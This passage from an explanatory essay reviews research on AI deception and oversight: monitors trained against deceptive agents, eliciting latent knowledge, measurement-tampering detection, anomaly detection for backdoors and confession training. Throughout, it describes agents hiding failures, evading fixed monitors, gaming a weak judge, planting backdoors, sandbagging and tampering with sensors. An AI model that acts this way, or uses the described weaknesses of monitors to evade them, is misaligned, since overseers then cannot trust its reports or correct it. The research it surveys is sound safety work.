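| Monitor trained along with the agent | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
| The same, with a weaker monitor | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The most informative comparison is between the fixed and trained monitors that write accusations, because they differ only in whether the monitor keeps learning. In role-play, the difference was very large. Li and colleagues report that under the fixed verdict monitor, deception fell at first, then rose sharply. They argue that once a single evasive answer gets past a fixed monitor, training reinforces it. The detector in REALab failed in a similar way. In shopping, the trained monitor's lead over the fixed one was within the margin of error for Qwen3-8B. With the two smaller agents, the trained monitor raised the rate of success without forbidden tools to 67% and 80%, while no other method exceeded 18%.

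Some of the evasions would have satisfied a careless rater. One agent, trained with general safety ratings, admitted to the backdoors but said it had introduced them "inadvertently", which would have passed if the rater checked only whether the agent had confessed.

The preprint overstates how much deception the task reward caused. It reports that training on the task reward alone pushed the deception rate to nearly 100% in all three tasks, but in role-play the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 69% to 31%. In search, the agent trained this way used the forbidden tool in every episode but concealed this in its source statement in only about 5%, so a rater who read the statement could usually have caught it. The search result is therefore better evidence that the monitor can enforce a rule than that it can prevent lying.

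The measured verifier error was below the theorem's limit, at 0.18c with Qwen3-8B as verifier and 0.49c with the weakest verifier tested. But these are average errors, and the theorem's limit applies to the error on every possible record. An agent in training tends to find the records on which the verifier does worst, so an average just under the limit is little reassurance.

When Li and colleagues removed the program that checks quotations, the verifier approved about half of the unfounded responses. The monitor still caught 97.5% of violations, but the agent used the forbidden tool in nearly every episode. Presumably the penalty now fell on honest episodes too, which left the agent little reason to be honest.

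In the weaker-monitor test, a 3-billion-parameter model watched the 8-billion-parameter agent. It caught less during training and usually needed more updates, but the final results were about the same. The verifier was still an 8-billion-parameter model, so the test shows that a weaker model can find the evidence when a model as capable as the agent judges it. People overseeing a much stronger system may have no such judge, and may have to ask the system itself what happened.

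### Work done for the inspector

Fines and monitors both target concealment, and an agent can avoid being accused of it by documenting everything. This is overjustification, and a fine for hiding does not prevent it. In the version of Example A with a very suspicious rater and a 10% chance of success, the agent attempts the installation openly instead of stopping, and it is never fined because it hides nothing.

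Inspection can help by showing that an agent with a silent log stopped and did not hide a failure. This rater gives a silent log −4.4 without an inspection and 1 if an inspection shows that the agent stopped. The open attempt gets −2.5, so stopping has the higher expected reward once developers inspect more than 35% of episodes. A developer who inspects just over 10% of episodes and penalizes hiding heavily would deter the hidden failures in the first version, but the agent would still make the wasteful open attempt instead of stopping.

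Mistaken accusations make the problem worse. In Example B, installing NumPy quietly is worth 2.0 and installing it verbosely is worth 1.5. Suppose an inspector checks every episode and knows the true value of the work, but sometimes mistakes a quiet success for concealment and fines the agent 17 points. Since half of the installations succeed, wrongly fining just 6% of quiet successes lowers the agent's average reward by just over half a point, so it switches to verbose logging. With a larger fine, fewer mistakes would make it switch.

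Li and colleagues instruct their verifier to ignore poor work and failed tasks and consider only honesty, so the penalty gives an agent no reason to be brief. In one of their examples, an agent trained with the adaptive monitor fully admits to planting the backdoors. It then promises a security audit, independent experts, regular reports and possible compensation, though nothing in its instructions suggests it can arrange any of this. The monitor checks the agent's statements against the record, which can't contradict a promise about the future.

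Developers can reduce the incentive to over-document by checking the outcome directly when that is easy, for example by running a program that needs NumPy instead of reading the log.

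## Asking the agent what it knows

Running a program that needs NumPy shows whether NumPy is installed, but some facts have no such test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a person. The person receives all the same data but can't interpret the laser readings, so the drone may have a much better idea of the shape and distance of what is in front of it. Showing the person more would not help, because they already have the full record, but they could still ask the drone.

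Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training an AI system to report what it believes about facts that are latent, meaning hidden from the people asking. The system may observe these facts directly or only infer them.

### Two reporters with the same training score

In the report that introduced the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues start with the obvious method. The vault's predictor has to work out what is going on in the building before it can predict the video. They attach a second output, the reporter, to the part of the network that does this and train it to answer questions in words. They train it only on situations that people understand, where a weak AI operates the vault and everyone can see any tampering with the sensors. Developers hope that the reporter will stay honest when a stronger system runs the vault and people can no longer follow what it does.

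An honest reporter would remove the reason to fake the picture. In the earlier burglary example, keeping old footage as a backup raised a plan's grade from 95% to 99.95%. If people graded plans on the reporter's answer to "Is the diamond still there?", that plan would get 95% with or without the footage, and a plan that only played old footage would get zero.

Christiano and colleagues consider a simplified case in which the predictor and the person both reason with networks of linked probabilities. The predictor's network records what is at each point in space. The person's network has a single entry for the diamond, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The reporter they want, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the predictor's network and converts its position into one of the person's categories. But training might instead produce a reporter that uses only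 the video and the list of actions to work out what a person would conclude, and reports that. Christiano and colleagues call this the human simulator, and Friedl and colleagues call it the evaluation simulator, because the judge need not be a person.

| What happens | Person watching the video | Direct translator | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak system, diamond stays | There | There | There |
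| Weak system, thief takes it on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Weak system, thief takes it behind a crude drawing taped to the lens | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Strong system, thief takes it behind flawless old footage | There | Gone | There |

Training can include only the first three rows, because nobody can label the last one correctly. The two reporters give identical answers on those three rows, so training error gives no reason to prefer the honest one. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the simulator has lower training error because it reproduces the mistake.

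If a fake picture fools the owner, a simulator repeats the owner's false belief, so it is useless when the owner needs it. Grading plans on its answers would bring back the incentive to tamper. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would produce the translator anyway, because the predictor already has a model of the situation and translating from that model may be the most natural way to answer. They wanted an argument that training would do this but did not have one.

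### Honesty as a property of a diagram

Friedl and colleagues formalize this worry as a theorem. They use causal influence diagrams, as Everitt and colleagues did for tampering (Everitt co-wrote both papers). In these diagrams, an arrow from a fact to a decision means that the agent sees the fact when it decides, and an arrow from a fact to the score means that the fact affects the score.

The AI in the running example answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. When asked whether the sun was shining, it can make a good guess because sunshine affects all three measurements. The developers have only the same reports, so they cannot check whether the guess is right, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

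An answer is truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, given what it sees. Suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but untrue. If another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes and overrules a correct call, his decision is also honest but untrue.

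An agent is robustly capable if it chooses the highest-scoring policy under every possible change in its environment. For example, a weather station's wind gauge may jam and always show "no wind". If developers check an AI's wind reports against a different station, a robustly capable AI stops repeating the jammed gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the first station's other measurements.

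Under these definitions, Friedl and colleagues prove that if an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, its honest answers are exactly the true ones, so rewarding truth also rewards honesty. Even when the observations don't determine the answer, an agent that is rewarded for true answers does best by giving its best guess. Feedback can therefore teach an agent to answer honestly wherever somebody can check its answers.

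The agent's answers must also stay honest when nobody checks or rewards them. Friedl and colleagues contrast this with a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer will give it to the winner. A deployed model gets no reward for an honest answer, so training has to give it a goal that still leads it to answer honestly.

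### When the evaluator makes mistakes

In the formal model, an evaluator gives a verdict on each question, and the agent scores 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, in some training situation, the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the mistakes are learnable, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and behaves as an evaluation simulator.

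An answer's average score is the probability that it matches the verdict, so the answer with the highest average score is the most probable verdict. By assumption, this differs from the most probable truth, which a capable enough agent knows.

This could easily happen with raters like those in the study by Wen and colleagues, who accepted about 65% of the trained model's wrong answers on one version of the question task. Suppose developers trained a reporter on those raters' verdicts, and the reporter could recognize wrong answers but not tell which ones the raters would catch. On the wrong answers, it would match the raters' verdicts 65% of the time by calling them right and 35% of the time by calling them wrong. Random mistakes are much less harmful. If an evaluator reverses one verdict in ten at random, the honest answer still scores 90%, and no other answer does better.

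This theorem covers almost all settings in which the agent makes one decision and its answer affects only its score. It doesn't cover a vault reporter whose answer might make the owner call the police.

### When the evaluator is perfect in training

The paper's main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make at least one in some situation outside it. It also assumes that the training method does not favor any one of the agents that are robustly capable in the training situations, so as far as the developers know, it could produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

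1. Take two goals. One gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, and the other gives a point for the answer that matches the evaluator's verdict.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so the same policies are best for both goals in every training situation.
3. An agent that pursues the evaluator's verdict everywhere is therefore as good as possible in training by either standard, and an indifferent method may return it.
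4. In a situation outside training where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although it knows the right one.

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer labels the training examples, which are simple enough that every label is right. The agent may learn to recognize correct code, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. These would produce different labels only for code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training set contains no such code.

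The argument shows that correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. Its assumption holds if the evaluator errs in even one unusual situation, so the theorem applies equally to a reporter that would lie once in a million cases and one that would lie every day. Because a simulator is wrong only where its evaluator is wrong, better evaluators still reduce the damage, though any imperfect evaluator leaves some risk.

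### Training that is not indifferent

Indifference is the easiest assumption to challenge. Real training methods have biases, as the thneeb example showed, and a method that happened to favor translators would produce an honest reporter from the same data, which the theorem allows. But Friedl and colleagues define indifference by what developers know, so a developer would need a reason to believe the bias exists before relying on it. For simple test worlds, such as a grid with a diamond and two cameras, ARC sees little reason to expect the simulator to be easier to learn than the translator, and thinks simply training a classifier should work.

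Developers could also try to make training favor the translator, for example by penalizing complexity, since a reporter that imitates a person needs a model of how people think. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from the way we do, translating may be even more complicated than imitating a person. ARC's contest required entries to handle that case and the case where imitating the person takes far less computation than translating.

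Another idea was to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict or sensitive to changes inside the predictor, on the theory that a simulator ignores most of the predictor's knowledge. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible, then picks one using the predictor's internal state as a random number. Its answers vary with that state but contain none of the predictor's knowledge.

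Changing the training data has a similar problem. A person could run the vault during training and try to fool other people, then label the outcomes correctly. A reporter that simulated the fooled observers would get those labels wrong. But a reporter that simulated the person running the vault would get them all right, and would fail when a system used a trick that this person could not have thought of. For reasons like this, ARC suspected that better data would not be enough and that the training objective would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its behavior.

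The main theorem doesn't cover methods that read the model's internals if those methods let developers prefer one capable agent to another. Friedl and colleagues name interpretability tools, which study what happens inside a network, as a possible source of feedback, but they offer no solution themselves. They also set aside a harder problem by assuming that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables. If a system's model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to a diamond, it isn't clear what an honest answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" would be.

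### Looking for fake diamonds inside the model

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) describes such methods as aiming to find patterns in a model's activations that point to the truth even when its output is false. Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, and a probe is a small classifier that reads them.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how well this works. It includes four sets of examples in which several measurements track an outcome and can all be wrong together.

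- *Diamond in a vault*: short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a list that starts out containing a diamond. The measurements are the greatest shine in the list, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list includes the word "Diamond".
- *Generated stories*: stories by GPT-4 about an AI that must earn a certain profit. The measurements are GPT-4's guesses at what an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records.
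- *Text properties*: passages that a model rewrites under a list of conditions. The task is to tell whether the last condition held, and the measurements are three features that it should have added to the text.
- *Function correctness*: programs, most of them written by AI, with test results as the measurements.

In one fake from the vault programs, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the functions that report shine and print the list. The robber then removes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

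Each set has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The vault's training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives (all measurements good, diamond present) and 10% were fake positives (all measurements good, diamond gone). Detection methods can use the programs and measurements but have no labels showing which positives are fake. The setup imitates a situation in which developers understand a system's early behavior but lose track of it as training goes on.

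The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For comparison, the team also trained detectors on the true labels, which developers in this position wouldn't have.

The simplest baseline trains an ordinary language model on the trusted examples and hopes that it learns "diamond present" instead of "measurements good", the same gamble as ARC's reporter. Three other methods start from a model already trained to predict the measurements and add a probe:

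- *Evidence of tampering* trains a probe to recognize untrusted examples in which the measurements disagree, on the theory that botched tampering resembles successful tampering inside the model.
- *Dirtiness* trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones and expects fakes to look less like the trusted ones than real positives do.
- *Concept erasure* deletes from the activations the direction that encodes "all measurements good", then trains a probe on the trusted examples with what is left.

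Another method, exclusion fine-tuning, trains a model in a separate run to predict the individual measurements and give an overall verdict, but leaves part of the untrusted data out of the verdict training.

On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines. The paper's results section reports that none of them came close to the probe trained on true labels, but its summary of the datasets reports that all four did. On the stories, looking for evidence of tampering worked best but was far from perfect, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Looking for evidence of tampering also beat the baselines on the text task. On program correctness, no method improved much on the baselines.

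That last failure may have happened because the model lacked the knowledge the probe was meant to extract. The model predicted the vault's individual measurements almost perfectly (0.97 on the same kind of scale) but scored only 0.77 on the results of program tests. Roger and colleagues also point out that their most successful method looks for failed tampering that leaves strong evidence behind, and neither the text task nor the program task contains any.

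These models were small even then, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, and the results are best read as a first attempt. The examples were also fixed, so no agent was trying to get past the detector. The REALab agent that learned to nudge its blocks gradually suggests that this makes a big difference.

### The normal reason for a prediction

A probe for truth has to find the right direction among many that fit the trusted data. ARC's alternative, mechanistic anomaly detection, has the easier task of checking whether the model is predicting a diamond on camera for the usual reason.

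Suppose the diamond appears on camera in the training examples because light reflects from a stable object in the vault. If researchers could explain how the model's internal calculations predict this, they could test whether the explanation still holds in a new case. A robber might swap the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The picture would stay the same, but the old explanation would fail, because the model would now predict the picture by representing a robber who copied the diamond's appearance. ARC suggests that the test would detect even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom, since a diamond normally stays the same by being left undisturbed.

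The detector looks for unusual processing inside the model, even when the input looks ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It doesn't require anyone to know what the trick was or to translate the model's concepts into human ones. The same test might expose a scheming model that predicts videos accurately in training in order to survive and then lies once deployed, because different mechanisms would produce its answers in training and in deployment.

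ARC proposed hidden triggers, or backdoors, as a practical test. Researchers train a model to behave normally on clean data but produce a large number when the input contains a secret trigger, and the detector has to flag those inputs. The test is hardest when the defender has to commit to a detector before the attacker plants the trigger.

When ARC described the plan, it still needed a precise definition of an explanation, a way to judge how much of a particular prediction an explanation covers, and a method for finding explanations in real networks. It thought there was a good chance that finding these explanations would be impossible.

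Experiments have used a looser version, in which detectors compare a model's internal features in new situations with those from a trusted environment. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many features and scoring rules on models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous cases very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the methods may be useful where stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways of testing them.

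In the vault example, a false alarm does the owner little harm, because the system can choose another plan. But the system searches through many plans, so if the detector misses even one fake in a hundred, the search may find that one. A detector that does well on randomly chosen fakes can therefore do much worse against fakes that an optimizer has selected.

### Paying for confessions

OpenAI has tried the more direct approach of asking the model what it did wrong and rewarding it for telling the truth. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. After answering a request, the model writes a second output that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether its own answer achieved it, and any doubts or judgment calls. A judge model scores this confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't affect the score for the original answer,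 so a model that cheated can keep the reward for cheating and also be rewarded for admitting it.

The judge can make mistakes, so the model could in principle learn to fool it. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easier way to get the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so it gets more reward on average by tricking the grader. If the judge would accept a false denial half the time, the model still does better to confess as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can show exactly how it cheated.

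They tested this by using the same weak judge for both outputs. The model had to write texts with prescribed sentence lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of these violations in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose throughout and eventually reached nearly 100%.

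This doesn't conflict with the theorem on learnable mistakes, even though the judge's errors were clearly learnable, because Friedl and colleagues' evaluator reaches its verdict independently of the agent's answer. A confession gives the judge something new to look at, and checking one sentence is much easier than checking a whole letter for every possible fault. The advantage disappears when there is no evidence the judge could check. If a model confessed to swapping a diamond for a perfect replica, for example, the judge might have no way to confirm it.

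Barak and colleagues also used tests unlike the training tasks to compare confessions before and after training. When the model had done nothing wrong, training made little difference. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was much more likely to tie the misbehavior to a specific goal it had failed. Results varied between tests and seemed to get worse on one in which a model could avoid losing its deployment by scoring below 50%. Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say why, which is what developers would most want to know.

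Confessions were also more likely to be wrong when the model was confused than when it had misbehaved on purpose, so they offer little protection against the mistaken work reports that coding agents often write.

### Who would confess

The three kinds of agent should respond differently to this training. Take Example A, with a half-suspicious rater and an even chance that CUDA installs, and suppose an accepted confession adds c points. These figures are illustrative. If confessing doesn't change the original score, hiding errors and then confessing earns 4.5 + c, while logging them openly earns 3.5 + c. A reward agent therefore hides every failure from the user and admits it to the developers. The developers learn the truth, but training still rewards the agent for hiding failures from users.

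They could use the confession to correct the score. Hiding and confessing then earns 3.0 + c, less than logging errors, but the agent now has a reason to hide failures and deny it. Suppose the judge believes a denial with probability q, and developers also correct the score whenever it doesn't. Denial earns

3.0 + 1.5q + 0.5c(1 + q),

so the agent logs its errors only if c exceeds (3q − 1)/(1 − q). That is 1 point if a denial fools the judge half the time and 7 points if it fools the judge 80% of the time. OpenAI's choice to leave the original score alone avoids the need for a strong judge, and the price is that confessions report misbehavior without discouraging it, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge.

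An approval agent has less reason to confess if the person who rated its work will read the confession, because that person will then think less of the work. A schemer will deny anything that could get it caught. A model that confesses reliably in training could be an intended-value agent or a reward agent, so its confessions are better evidence of what it did than of what it wants.

### Does the habit carry over?

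Developers can reward confessions only where a judge can assess them, so, as with the reporter, it is unclear whether a model that admits what people can check will also admit what they can't. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found some transfer. They used worked examples instead of a separate reward to train models to make factual errors and then admit them. When interrogated afterward, the models were more likely to reveal hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even if the prompt pressed them to conceal these. The theorem allows this transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

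*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a related method that works whether or not the model would otherwise disclose what it knows. The method adds a small set of weights that makes a model describe what its latest round of training taught it, and it needs only the model and the data from that training. It detected all seven hidden behaviors that the researchers planted, such as giving harmful advice on one topic. An earlier technique missed some and reported behaviors that weren't there. The new method made roughly half as many false reports, but an auditor would still have to confirm each report.

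In both studies, the researchers had planted the secret themselves. Language models from Chinese companies provide a more natural test, because their developers trained them to avoid or misstate certain facts that outsiders can look up. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt and Cywiński, 2026) found that three techniques raised the share of truthful answers most reliably: removing the formatting that marks text as a conversation, showing the model a few example answers first, and training it on general examples of honesty. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1.

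In the same study, researchers asked the censored model whether its own answer was false. This worked nearly as well as giving the task to an uncensored model, which they used to estimate the best possible result. Probes trained on unrelated data were an alternative that required fewer resources. Censorship is a fairly easy case, though, because the training taught these models to keep quiet about certain subjects but gave them no reason to fool a lie detector. An agent that earned its reward by hiding failures might also learn to call its false reports true.
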